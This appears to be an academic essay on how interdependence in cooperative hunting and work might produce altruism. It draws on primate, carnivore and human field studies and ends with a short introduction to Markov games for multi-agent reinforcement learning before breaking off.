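Some chimpanzee hunts begin with a chance encounter, but others follow a "hunt patrol", in which the animals travel slowly and quietly together, scanning the trees for monkeys. Samuni and colleagues found that patrols preceded 54 percent of the hunts for which they could tell. The longest patrol lasted about four and three-quarter hours. The chimpanzees succeeded on about 85 percent of days with a patrol and 47 percent of hunting days without one. If their first attempt failed, they tried again on 86 percent of patrol days but only 10 percent of other days. Patrols were associated with greater success even after accounting for the larger number of hunters. It is unclear whether patrols make chimpanzees keener to hunt or whether chimpanzees that are already keen go on patrol.

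Urine samples from ten chimpanzees also contained more oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and other social behaviour, after hunts and patrols than after periods with no social contact. This suggests that joint hunting involves some of the same physiology as other social activities. It does not show that chimpanzees feel affection for their hunting partners, since oxytocin has other effects on emotion and behaviour.

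Chimpanzees at Kanyawara do not appear to search for monkeys, but they sometimes bark before a hunt. Mine, Slocombe and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal signals facilitate cooperative hunting in wild chimpanzees*, analysed 232 encounters with monkeys there over 23 years. Chimpanzees barked in 39 percent of these encounters, and those that barked were much more likely to take part in the hunt. When at least one had barked, a larger proportion of the party joined in, the hunt started sooner, and the first kill came more quickly.

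Tomasello and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there were no reports of calls specific to hunting. That claim needs revising, because chimpanzees' hunting barks differ acoustically from the barks they give in other situations. A bark before the chase is a reliable sign that the caller is about to hunt, which a hesitant partner in a Stag Hunt would want to know. It does not indicate who should go where, and the caller may be expressing excitement without intending to inform anyone.

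The barks may not cause the faster hunts either. Chimpanzees might both bark more and hunt more quickly when the monkeys are in a place where they are easy to catch. Mine and colleagues think this unlikely, because easy conditions should also have raised the chance of a kill, and barks did not reliably predict a kill. But the estimate for kills is too imprecise to give this argument much support, since it is compatible with odds anywhere from 30 percent lower to about two and a half times as high. Playing recorded barks to chimpanzees, as Mine and colleagues propose, would be a better test.

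### Which game the chimpanzees are playing

Gilby, like Hawkes, doubts that these hunts are a Stag Hunt, because the fruit is still there if a hunt fails. At Kanyawara, ripe fruit even makes a hunt more likely, and not just because fruit attracts larger parties. Tomasello and colleagues reply that by-product mutualism and the Stag Hunt differ only in that the Stag Hunt specifies the alternative to cooperating.

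The difference between a Stag Hunt and by-product mutualism matters more than the reply allows. In a Stag Hunt, going alone is worse than not going at all, so each hunter needs some assurance that the others will join. In by-product mutualism, a male may hunt for himself whatever the others do, and he does better if they join. Gombe, where a lone hunter succeeds half the time, looks like by-product mutualism. Taï looks more like a Stag Hunt, because a hunter there has little chance alone and chimpanzees on patrol give up chances to feed, passing many feeding trees without stopping, sometimes for hours. The same species may therefore be playing different games in different forests. This fits the general claim that ecology determines how much animals need each other, but it makes "the chimpanzee hunt" a poor single model of our ancestors' starting point.

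### Lions and wild dogs

Lions also hunt differently in different places. Boesch summarises field studies by Stander (1992) in Etosha, Namibia, and by Scheel and Packer (1991) in the Serengeti, Tanzania, which found that lions may take different roles and do not all put the same effort into a hunt. In Etosha, all the females in a group hunted, while in the Serengeti more females held back when the hunt was easy.

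We would expect this of hunters that respond to how much they are needed. If one lioness can probably make the kill, a second gains little by running and can still eat, but if the prey is hard to catch, her effort may decide whether any of them eat. Lions thus offer some support for the idea that need produces joint effort, but none for the further claim that it produces concern for a partner, because a selfish lioness would behave the same way.

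It is also unclear whether lions need to hunt in groups to get enough food. In some carnivore populations, food per animal tends to be highest for single hunters, lower in mid-sized groups, and sometimes higher again in the largest groups. Where this is so, food from hunting alone cannot explain why animals live in mid-sized groups. Lionesses also raise cubs together and defend territory, and a group may be better at keeping hyenas away from a kill. Samuni and colleagues note, however, that meat per animal increases with the number of hunters in several social carnivores. The findings may differ partly because most lion studies counted every group member as a hunter, including those that held back, and few measured the energy that hunting takes.

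African wild dogs fan out behind a zebra and chase it from different directions. Boesch classes this as coordination in time and space, one level below the complementary roles he sees at Taï. As with the blockers, the dogs might not need a plan. A dog looking only for its own best line of attack would help surround the zebra if it ran for whatever gap the others had left.

### Hunting with the family

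Cooperative hunters are often relatives, which makes it harder to tell whether they share food because they need one another to hunt. A wolf pack is usually a breeding pair with its offspring, and Harris's hawks, which hunt rabbits and hares together, do so mostly in family groups. Kin selection predicts that wolves will let packmates eat and will bring food home to the pups, whether or not they need one another to hunt. Lionesses in a pride are usually related too. Male chimpanzees spend their whole lives in the group they were born into, as *Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees* (2006) notes, so some of a male's hunting companions may be brothers or cousins.

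Eating together is weak evidence of generosity, because an animal may tolerate others at a carcass only to avoid a fight. Tomasello and colleagues point out that a lion, a wolf or a chimpanzee that tried to keep a large carcass from several hungry companions would lose more by fighting than by letting them eat.

Shared care of the young is a second confound. Lionesses nurse one another's cubs, and wolves and Harris's hawks often help to feed young that are not their own. If these species were unusually helpful in a laboratory, either hunting together or raising young together could be the reason. Humans do both, so studying them alone cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing species that do only one would be more informative. Chimpanzees hunt in groups, but mothers do nearly all the work of raising infants. Marmosets and tamarins share infant care without hunting large prey in teams.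 Chimpanzees should be more ready than these monkeys to give food to a companion if joint hunting is the main source of helpfulness, and less ready if shared infant care is.

The captive chimpanzees in the experiments described earlier did not share more after working together, and they did not help more readily during a joint task than outside one. Those results count against the idea that an inherited habit of group hunting is enough to create special concern for partners. They are weaker evidence about any effects of hunting together throughout life, since captive chimpanzees have little chance to hunt monkeys with companions.

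Comparing chimpanzees at Taï and Gombe avoids some of these problems. At both sites, males live with their kin and mothers raise infants mostly alone, but only Taï hunters usually need partners to make a catch. If that need creates concern for others, Taï chimpanzees should be readier than Gombe chimpanzees to help an injured or hungry companion when there is no meat to divide. The hunting records show only that Taï hunters treat one another better when dividing meat. Chimpanzees at both sites can also live on fruit, so even a finding of no difference would not show whether animals that would starve without their partners develop concern for them.

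## Whether cooperation for mutual benefit can ground genuine altruism

An animal that would starve without its partner has a selfish reason to keep that partner alive, and it could act on that reason without caring about the partner at all. Tomasello and colleagues nevertheless claim that early humans' dependence on one another "led inevitably to altruism", because people naturally wanted to help the partners they needed. For a hunter who lives by joint hunting, the argument goes like this:

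1. The hunter depends on his partner for food.
2. His partner's welfare therefore serves his own interests.
3. Natural selection therefore favours helping the partner when the help more than repays its cost.
4. A direct concern for the partner produces this help more reliably than calculating each time whether it will pay.
5. Natural selection therefore favours genuine concern for the partner, meaning a desire for her good for its own sake.

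The early steps have weaknesses. The evidence that our ancestors needed to hunt together is indirect, and a hunter who needs a partner may have little stake in any one companion if he could easily replace her. He would also rather somebody else rescued her. Tomasello and colleagues answer this last objection, following the biologist Amotz Zahavi, by pointing out that kin selection has the same problem, since a man whose brother is drowning would prefer another relative to jump in. Relatives still help each other a great deal, so the problem probably reduces help without preventing it.

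These doubts limit how often the argument applies. The step from helping to caring is more contentious.

### Help that repays its cost

Tomasello and colleagues suppose that a companion's survival would let a hunter leave 1.3 more offspring, perhaps because she helps him live longer. If he gives up 1.2 offspring to save her, he still gains 0.1 overall, so the rescue is not altruistic in the biological sense that West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011) use in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*. West and colleagues use the word correctly, and Tomasello and colleagues invite confusion when they call such help altruistic.

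But the label does not determine the rescuer's motive, just as it does not determine the motive of parents who love their children. The objection therefore shows only that interdependence does not explain biological altruism, and the argument for concern does not require it to. If anything, a desire that does not lower its holder's fitness overall is easier to explain, because selection will not tend to remove it.

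### Whether an egoist would help just as reliably

Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately want only things for themselves, such as pleasure, safety or prestige. Batson (1991), a psychologist who argues that altruism exists, concedes that egoism is the simpler theory but does not think this settles the matter. An egoist who understood how much he needed his partner would tend her wounds just as an altruist would, but he would want her to recover only as a means to something else. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither*, describes the resulting impasse, in which evolutionary reasoning seems unable to favour either theory if egoistic minds can evolve to behave just as altruistic ones do.

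In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson had tried to avoid this impasse by asking which kind of mind would help more reliably. The philosopher Stephen Stich reconstructs their argument in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006). They focus on parents, because parental care matters so much to human reproduction that selection almost certainly shaped the desires behind it. A parent might care about the child's welfare as an end in itself, or might be a hedonist, who ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think an altruistic mind would have been less likely to arise or would use more energy, so they compare the two on reliability.

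Stich finds three of Sober and Wilson's four arguments unconvincing. They argue that a hedonistic parent might feel no distress when the child is in trouble, or too little to outweigh the pleasure of eating ice cream. Stich replies that fear depends on the same kind of link between belief and feeling, and evolution produced minds in which the sight of a tiger causes much more fear than the thought of a stubbed toe. Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both hedonistic and altruistic motives has a backup. If each motive led to help nine times in ten and they failed independently, both would fail only once in a hundred. Stich replies that backups have drawbacks too, and that people have no spare heart or liver.

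He takes the remaining argument more seriously. A hedonist helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better, or that not helping will make her feel bad, and experience could change that belief. A hedonistic parent who gets up every night for a sick baby and feels no better for it might decide to stay in bed, and the baby could die. An altruistic parent doesn't need any such belief in order to help.

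Stich replies that the hedonist may be unable to lose the belief that he will feel bad unless he helps his child. Stich points to what he calls sub-doxastic states, which work like beliefs in reasoning but hardly respond to evidence and are usually inaccessible to introspection. For example, someone with a completely mistaken theory of grammar can still speak correctly by following rules he is unaware of. If the hedonist's belief is a state of this sort, he will help as reliably as the altruist. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out that parents are hedonists.

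His reply works better for some hedonists than for others. A parent who is already upset and firmly expects that helping will relieve her distress may still notice other ways to relieve it, such as walking out of earshot. Selection would also have to rule out those alternatives. But a parent who is unshakeably convinced that she will feel bad unless she helps would see no alternative, so she could be as dependable as an altruist.

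The reliability argument is also weaker for partners than for children. A parent who neglects a child risks having no grandchildren, whereas a hunter can often find another partner. A partner can also quickly become useless. Unwavering concern is therefore less clearly an advantage between partners, and a hunter may do better by sometimes checking whether the partnership is still useful.

### The cost of thinking

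Checking takes effort, however. Schulz later argued in *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016) that the kinds of psychology behind helping differ in cognitive efficiency, and that organisms often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motivation. This could resolve the impasse, because two minds that behave identically may need different amounts of thought to do so. A hunter who wants his companion to be well for her own sake has to notice that she is bleeding and work out how to stop it. A calculating egoist also has to consider what he would lose if she died, who could replace her and whether someone else will help.

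How much a hunter should think before helping depends on how often thinking would change the decision. With the numbers used earlier, a hunter gives up 1 to help a companion and gets back 1.8 if the companion is useful, a net gain of 0.8, but gets nothing back if the companion is useless. If nine companions in ten are useful, a hunter who always helps gains 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 on average. A hunter who correctly picks out the useful ones gains 0.72, minus whatever is lost by thinking. Always helping is therefore better if that loss is more than 0.1. If only half the companions are useful, always helping loses 0.1 on average and choosing correctly gains 0.4, so always helping is better only if thinking loses the hunter more than 0.5. Unconditional concern is thus more likely to evolve where people need nearly everyone around them, as they might in a small band that can only get food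 together.

But a hunter can avoid deliberating without caring about anyone. He could follow a rule of bandaging whoever is bleeding, without wanting anything for her sake or his own. Stich's unshakeably convinced parent doesn't have to deliberate much either. The argument that thinking takes effort is therefore a better argument against the calculating egoist than for the altruist.

### Why people prefer partners who care

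Sincere motives may also help people get chosen as partners. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, imagine someone choosing between two partners who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when it suits him, while Ann values doing so for its own sake. Ann is the better choice, because Bob will cheat when he can gain by it.

Bob therefore has to hide his motives, and since people gossip, one mistake could ruin his reputation. Suppose cheating would gain him 1, and getting caught would lose him future partnerships worth 50. He should cheat only if he is more than 98 percent sure of getting away with it. Estimating those odds each time also takes effort. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to get a good moral reputation may be to be a genuinely moral person.

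They propose that this happened in two steps. People first shared fairly for selfish reasons, because those who offered less lost their partners. Competition among good partners then favoured people who wanted to be fair for its own sake. Even a single such person could do well among calculating cooperators, because others would prefer her as a partner. By contrast, someone who shares in a population where nobody reciprocates loses what she gives away.

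This advantage exists only if people can tell Ann from Bob. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others in which participants judged a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought best of him if he chose the boy quickly, and they thought less of him if he took a long time, even if he chose the boy in the end. When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to take his time. People evidently care how someone reaches a decision. But these participants already knew how long he had taken, so the experiment does not show that people can detect a real companion's motives.

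A study of 122 secondary-school students, which Baumard and colleagues also cite, is better evidence that people can tell who cooperates. The students anonymously decided whether to share with others, then guessed what their classmates had decided. They guessed better than chance, and more accurately for friends and for classmates they disliked than for other classmates. More cooperative students also tended to be friends with one another. Still, if people's guesses are merely better than chance, a careful Bob would have plenty of opportunity to go undetected.

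Ainslie (2013) suggests that self-interest could produce Ann's behaviour too. If fairness is in a person's long-term interest, the temptation to cheat today is a problem of self-control, like a smoker's temptation to have one more cigarette. Someone who treats each choice as a predictor of later ones may resist cheating even when nobody is watching, because giving in once would make him expect to give in again. He might be as safe a partner as Ann, in which case others would have no reason to prefer her.

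### When the partner stops being useful

Concern for partners may outlast their usefulness, even if it evolved because they were useful. Suppose a hunter's partner breaks her leg, and the hunter's stake in her is 0.6 if she will hunt again and zero if she won't. With the same costs and benefits as before, a calculating hunter will help only if the partner's chance of recovery is above about 56 percent. A hunter who cares about her may nurse her even when she has no chance of hunting again.

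A hunter who nurses an injured woman more than his own stake in her justifies gives something up, but he may also become more attractive as a partner. Robert Trivers noted in 1971 that a calculating helper is liable to cheat when the victim is unlikely to survive. People who risk injury on every hunt will want companions who would still care about them when they are no longer useful. Partner choice can therefore favour the hunter's loyalty, provided that other people learn how he treated her.

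The case is different when the hunter's healthy partner is about to join a distant band for good. She has been useful to him for years, but his stake in her will end on a known day. If his concern closely follows that stake, it should weaken as her departure approaches. Somewhat similarly, players in Pleasant and Barclay's experiments became less willing to save a partner when a good replacement was available.

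Such cooling would not prove that he had never cared, just as falling out of love does not prove that someone was never in love. On Stich's account, a desire is instrumental if it depends on a belief that satisfying it will lead to something else the person wants. If the hunter stops caring whether she is safe as soon as he hears about the move, he probably wanted her safe for the sake of future hunts. If the desire outlasts the news and fades over months apart, lack of contact may have weakened it, and he may well have wanted her safety for its own sake until then.

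The argument is hardest to apply to a stranger whom the hunter will never meet again, because he never had a stake in her welfare. Yet Baumard and colleagues report that, in anonymous experiments, most people commonly respect others' interests even when they gain nothing by it. They compare everyday helpfulness to mutual insurance, such as the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. Every member paid in and only some collected, but each was better off in expectation. Similarly, people who give lifts or hold doors help others who have never helped them, and earn a reputation that may bring them help later.

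This can explain help to strangers when other people will hear about it, but not help to someone on a distant road with no witnesses. The most likely evolutionary explanation for that help is that a moral sense which evolved because it improves people's reputations also operates when they have no reputation to gain. The five-step argument needs an addition like this to explain the hunter's kindness, because he never depended on this stranger. Although the kindness is then a mistake in evolutionary terms, much as it is in the rival theory that people still behave as if they lived in small bands, it can still be sincere.

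### Partiality and fairness

Sincere concern for a partner can also conflict with morality. A hunter who gives his best friend the largest piece of meat cares about her, but he treats everyone else who worked for it unfairly. Baumard and colleagues agree that friendship and parental care are forms of favouritism and not intrinsically moral, because fairness may require giving something to people whose welfare does not matter to the giver, or even harms his interests.

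Their own explanation of fairness depends on what people could get elsewhere. Suppose that two hunters contribute equally to a catch worth 8, and that each needs 2 to live on but could get only 1 alone. If there is nobody else to hunt with, the stronger can keep 6, and the weaker has to accept 2 or starve. If many other hunters would split a catch equally, the weaker can refuse anything less than 4. Shares should be proportional to contributions. A hunter who puts in three times as much effort as his companion should get 6 to her 2, because otherwise he would do better by taking her role in three hunts. A more talented hunter can also ask for more, since she would make any party more productive.

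Fairness of this kind requires people to be free to leave any particular partner, even if they cannot live without partners. A hunter who depends completely on one person has a large stake in her survival, but she can also exploit him. Concern for a particular partner and fair treatment therefore thrive under somewhat different conditions.

Foragers often have this freedom, although it has limits. Baumard and colleagues quote an ethnographer of the Chenchu, a people of India, who reported that a man could escape a quarrel by moving away but usually had only two or three other groups to join. If he was notorious for antisocial behaviour, perhaps none would keep him for long. The threat of exclusion is strong in these conditions, but two or three groups may be too few to guarantee anyone an equal share.

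Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, supports the overall approach but thinks it doesn't fully explain what is special about human moral thinking. Other animals also choose partners. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish, and lose these clients if they eat the clients' mucus instead. The risk of losing clients encourages cleaners to behave well, presumably without any sense of fairness.

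Warneken suggests that overriding merit to help people in need is essential to human fairness. This is hard to derive from bargaining. A woman with a broken leg contributes nothing to the hunt, and no other group wants her, so bargaining would leave her with almost no meat. Mutual insurance might give her a share if everyone could expect to be injured at some point, but it gives people less reason to help someone with a disability they know they will never have.

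Even if the partner-choice theory is correct, it does not quite explain altruism. Baumard and colleagues point out that utilitarian philosophers might admire someone who would sacrifice herself and her partners for the good of the wider group, but few people would want her as a partner. Partner choice therefore favours fairness over self-sacrifice. Wanting to be fair for its own sake also differs from wanting another person's good, since someone might scrupulously share meat with a person she dislikes.

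Tomasello and colleagues explain impartial standards differently. They suggest that humans can picture a joint task as if from above, with roles anyone could fill. This lets them form rules that apply to everyone, including themselves. A man who takes honey that others need may still enjoy it, but he feels guilty because he judges himself as a representative of his group would.

This could explain why people hold themselves to the standards they expect of others. But the account ties these standards to group membership, so it explains impartiality within a society better than moral concern for outsiders.

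### Telling concern from calculation

These arguments could at most show that genuine concern would have been an advantage, not that people actually have it. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, thinks it far from clear that they do, and warns that looking for an evolutionary explanation may be premature. To find out, an observer has to change the situation and see whether the help continues:

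| Change in the situation | Someone who helps for his own ends | Someone who cares about his partner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever find out | Helps only if her recovery still benefits him | Helps as before |
| She can no longer be useful | Stops once he realises this | Continues, at least for a while |
| A better partner becomes available | Loses interest in her safety | May change partners but still wants her to be safe |
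| Someone else offers to help her | Objects if he wanted the credit | Is glad, provided the help is as good |
| She would be better off without him | Tries to keep her | Helps her leave, if it does not cost him too much |

Some of these changes reveal less than they seem to. Secrecy removes the desire for a good reputation as a motive, but a hunter who needs his partner alive will still help her in secret, and he will be glad if someone else rescues her. The last change is more informative, because his stake in her and his concern for her would lead him to act in opposite ways. Suppose he learns of a band upriver where she would eat better and live near her sister. If he depends on her, he has a strong selfish reason to keep quiet, and if nobody would ever find out that he knew, doing so wouldn't damage his reputation.

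Telling her would be good evidence of concern, but some egoists would tell her too. One might be convinced that he would feel guilty if he didn't, and another might follow Ainslie's strategy and treat each choice as a test of his future conduct. In principle, an experimenter could offer the first egoist a drug that would prevent the guilt. If he believed it would work, he should take it and keep quiet, whereas a man who cared about her would still want her to know about the other band. But if he were so convinced of the guilt that he expected it even with the drug, he would tell her anyway, just as a man who cared would.

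## Whether interdependent work makes people more prosocial in general

Having to work with others might make a person kinder to her partners, to the wider group they belong to (such as their village or religion), or to strangers who have nothing to do with the work. Stakeholder theory predicts kindness to partners and to possible partners in their group, but not to strangers she will never need. Kindness to strangers would be the best evidence of general prosociality, a disposition to benefit others that holds with new partners, on new tasks, and when helping is optional and requires sacrifice.

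Some researchers have compared people whose livelihoods require different amounts of cooperation. These comparisons cover whole working lives, but the people may have differed before they started work. Others have assigned people to teams at random, which removes that problem, but the teams lasted only weeks or months.

### Offers in fifteen societies

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. The paper also ranks the societies by how much economic life depends on cooperation with people outside the immediate family.

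The Lamalera whalers, who hunt in large groups of non-relatives, came top of this ranking and offered 57 percent on average. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families are almost self-sufficient, tied for last place and offered 26 percent. Across all the societies, a ranking one standard deviation higher went with an average offer about half a standard deviation higher.

Involvement in markets mattered about as much. The researchers measured it with an index that also included settlement size and political complexity, and together the two rankings explained 47 percent of the variance in average offers. The Lamalera also score twice as high as the Machiguenga on the market index, so comparing the two groups cannot show that hunting together made the whalers generous. Shona farmers in Zimbabwe tied with the Machiguenga for last place on cooperation but scored highest on markets,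 and they offered 44 percent. In Ecuador, the Quichua and Achuar of Conambo live together, often intermarry and also share last place on cooperation. Quichua proposers offered 25 percent and Achuar proposers 43 percent, although the experimenter paired players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same risk of rejection.

The rankings are rough, because the fieldworkers made them by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether economic life shaped the offers or the other way round.

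Because players usually faced an anonymous member of their own community, the game could at most reveal an effect on how people treat their own group. It is also an imperfect test of generosity, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will make a good offer. The dictator game removes that motive because the second player cannot reject the offer. The researchers ran it in only three of the societies, and those ranked lower on cooperation gave more. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who share last place, gave 32 percent, and the Orma of Kenya, one place above them, gave 31 percent. The Hadza of Tanzania, who rank well above both, gave 20 percent. Three societies are too few to establish a trend, but they do not support the idea that dependence on others makes people give more when they have no rejection to fear.

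People often play these games in ways that resemble a particular local custom. In Lamalera, a designated person cuts each catch into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. Proposers there, who were dividing cigarettes worth ten days' wages, may have treated the task like dividing a whale. The Hadza also depend on shared food, but they have different customs and attitudes about sharing it. They share meat widely but complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home.

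### Fishing in crews and fishing alone

Comparing people within one occupation avoids some of these problems. In *Ode to the Sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) studied 321 people who fish for a living in Brazil, 102 at sea and 219 on a lake about 50 kilometres away.

Sea fishers work in crews of two to eight, usually with the same people. Waves and currents make small boats dangerous, and the nets are too heavy for one person. Lake fishers go out alone in small boats. Both groups fish five to seven days a week, earn about the same and have almost no other work open to them. The sea fishers' dependence on a crew is therefore close to obligate.

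Everyone played several games anonymously. In the trust game, one player can send up to five points to another, the experimenter triples them, and the recipient decides how many to return. In the public goods game, each of three players decides how many of ten points to put into a common pot, and each player receives half a point for every point in the pot. Participants also divided ten points between themselves and an orphanage outside their society.

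| Average behaviour | Sea | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points sent in the trust game | 40% | 29% |
| Share of points returned in the trust game | 44% | 33% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 40% | 28% |
| Share put into the common pot | 42% | 35% |
| Share given to the orphanage | 46% | 38% |
| Players who chose stag in a Stag Hunt | 50% | 32% |

Some of these differences may reflect confidence that others will cooperate more than concern for them. In the trust game, a sender could expect to get back 1.3 points for each point sent at the sea, but slightly less than one at the lake, so even a selfish sea fisher could gain by trusting. In this Stag Hunt, a successful pair got 10 points each and a hare was worth 7, so stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 70 percent likely to choose it too. Only half the sea fishers chose stag, so those who did could expect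 5 points, less than they would have got from hare. They seem to have come to the game ready to cooperate, as suits work in a fishing crew.

The orphanage donation is the best test of generosity to strangers, because the giver could expect nothing back. The gap of about 7 percentage points between sea and lake fishers is as large as the gap in the public goods game, where the money went to other local fishers. But the sea fishers may have felt richer when they chose, because they had just played two other games that they knew would pay. The lake fishers chose in a separate session, months before they played those games. Also, about a quarter of the lake participants were women, compared with under 2 percent of the sea participants. Adjusting for gender, age, education and income reduced the gap in an overall index of cooperation from about 8 points to 6.

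Selection into the work seems unlikely to explain the results. Gneezy and colleagues met nobody who had moved between the lake and the sea. Excluding people who had moved to their village after they began fishing made little difference, and lake fishers who later left had behaved much like those who stayed. More cooperative families might have settled by the sea generations ago, though in one sea village 79 percent of participants' grandparents had already lived there.

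The researchers later gave the donation task to women in four of the villages who did not fish. The 20 lake women gave 27 percent and the 34 sea women gave 24 percent. This suggests that the work itself, rather than some other feature of life by the sea, made the fishers more generous, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups of women. If the result is right, the fishers' generosity had not spread to others in their villages.

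*Where do social preferences come from?* (2015) studied fishing teams that had to divide unpredictable catches. In a laboratory task, team members followed sharing norms similar to those they used at work, and the match was closer for people who had lived with a norm for longer. Long exposure may have changed them, but people who disliked their team's way of sharing may also have left, which would produce the same pattern.

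### Rice and wheat

Farming can make whole villages interdependent. According to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores*, traditional paddy rice took about twice as many hours of labour as wheat. Rice farmers also often shared irrigation systems, and sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time.

Rice and wheat regions also differ in climate and history, so it is hard to attribute differences between their people to the crop. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, compared two otherwise similar Chinese state farms, one growing rice and the other wheat, to which the government had assigned people almost at random. The farms started in the 1950s, according to *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat*, so any differences the crops caused arose quickly for cultural change.

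The rice farmers were less individualistic and showed more loyalty to a friend over a stranger. This loyalty measure is relative, so it would rise if they treated friends better, strangers worse, or both. In each case, the gap between how they treated friends and strangers was wider among the rice farmers. We would expect this if people care about those they need, whereas general prosociality would narrow the gap. But there was only one farm of each kind, so some unnoticed difference between the farms could be responsible.

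Talhelm and Oishi (2018), in *How Rice Farming Shaped Culture in Southern China*, stress that rice does not automatically make people collectivistic, and ask whether the culture can outlast farming now that less than 2 percent of the population farms. *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?* provides some evidence that it can spread without farming, reporting that newcomers' style of thinking grew closer to that of locals over time. A person's behaviour may therefore reflect the customs of her neighbours even if she has never depended on a partner for food.

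### Football in Iraq

Random assignment to teams can separate the effect of having particular partners from the effect of upbringing. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) studied Christian amateur footballers displaced by the Islamic State. She recruited 42 teams for a two-month league and randomly assigned each team to receive either three Muslim players or three more Christian players. The analyses cover 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

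Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. Some of that training was with former teammates, but 15 percent of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

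Mousa detected no change in behaviour outside football. The players were no more likely to attend a mixed dinner, to use a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, or to give a dollar to a neutral charity instead of a Christian organisation. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, though they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary. Their goodwill extended beyond their teammates to other Muslims in the league, but not to Muslims in general.

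Mousa points out that differences in effort may explain part of this, because driving 40 minutes to Mosul takes more effort than casting a vote. But regular training takes more time than a dinner, and it showed the largest effect, though players also get a game out of it. Most of these behaviours show willingness to mix with Muslims rather than to help them. Casting the vote and donating the dollar come closest to giving somebody something, and only voting changed.

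Players on mixed teams that reached the final behaved better towards Muslim strangers. Winning together may have made the experience good enough to change how players treated people outside the team. But teams whose members got on well may also have been more likely to win. Mousa treats the finding as exploratory.

Players on all-Christian teams depended on their teammates just as much as players on mixed teams did, so the experiment shows the effect of having Muslim teammates but not the effect of depending on teammates.

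### Teammates and opponents in India

A cricket experiment by Matt Lowe, published in 2021, comes closer to isolating the effect of shared interests. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams or to a control group. According to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, playing on the same team increased friendships and trade efficiency between castes, while playing against each other reduced both. The benefit therefore depended on whether the men's interests coincided, not on contact alone. Similarly, in the Dutch diary studies, conflict of interests predicted cooperation better than mutual dependence did.

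Competition did less harm in Iraq, where Mousa found no increase in prejudice among Christians who faced Muslims only as opponents. Referees gave no more yellow and red cards in matches between mixed and all-Christian teams than in other matches.

A later field experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis compared the effects of meeting many members of another group and having sustained contact with one. VoxDev reports that meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while sustained contact built social and economic ties. Neither effect fully generalised to the rest of the group.

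### How far the kindness reaches

The evidence is strongest that interdependent work makes people kinder to their partners and to others they meet through the same activity. The Iraqi and Indian experiments both found this effect, and because assignment was random, it can't be explained by friendlier people choosing mixed teams. The evidence that this kindness extends to the partners' wider group is weaker and depends on how wide the group is. The effect extended to other players in a football league and perhaps to other fishers in a village, but not to a whole religious group.

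The main evidence that interdependent work makes people more prosocial towards strangers is the sea fishers' gift to an orphanage. They had all worked in crews for at least two years, so a two-month league may be too short to have this effect. But the rice farmers had worked interdependently for far longer, and they favoured friends over strangers more. The kind of stranger may also matter. Orphans threaten nobody, whereas many Iraqi Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in the attacks on them. Tomasello and colleagues' account predicts that concern stops at rival groups.

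It is unclear how long any of these effects would last without further joint work. Mousa's longest follow-up, at six months, measured whether people trained together, and the training itself could have sustained the goodwill. The sea fishers were still going out with their crews when they gave to the orphanage. A stronger test would follow people after they had stopped needing their partners, and give them a chance to make a sacrifice to help someone they had never needed.

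## Joint action and shared reward as two ways to make agents interdependent

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to depend on others for food, so they compare groups such as sea fishers and lake fishers, which may also differ in other ways. With artificial agents, they can build two environments that differ only in how much the agents need each other. They can also choose what each agent is rewarded for, including its partner's success.

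### Markov games

The usual model of such a world is a Markov game, which extends a payoff table like the Stag Hunt's over many steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define a two-player version with these parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, such as where two wolves and their prey are standing
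- the actions open to each player
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function for each player, which turns the current state and both actions into a number
- an observation function, which determines how much of the state each player can see

A player's long-term payoff is the average value of

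r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The ordinary Stag Hunt is a Markov game with a single state.

A designer can make agents interdependent by requiring joint action, which means setting up the transition function so that nothing useful happens unless both agents act. The designer can also use shared reward, which means setting up the reward functions so that each agent receives something when the other does well. An agent then benefits from its partner's success even if the partner achieves it alone.

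### Worlds in which one agent is not enough

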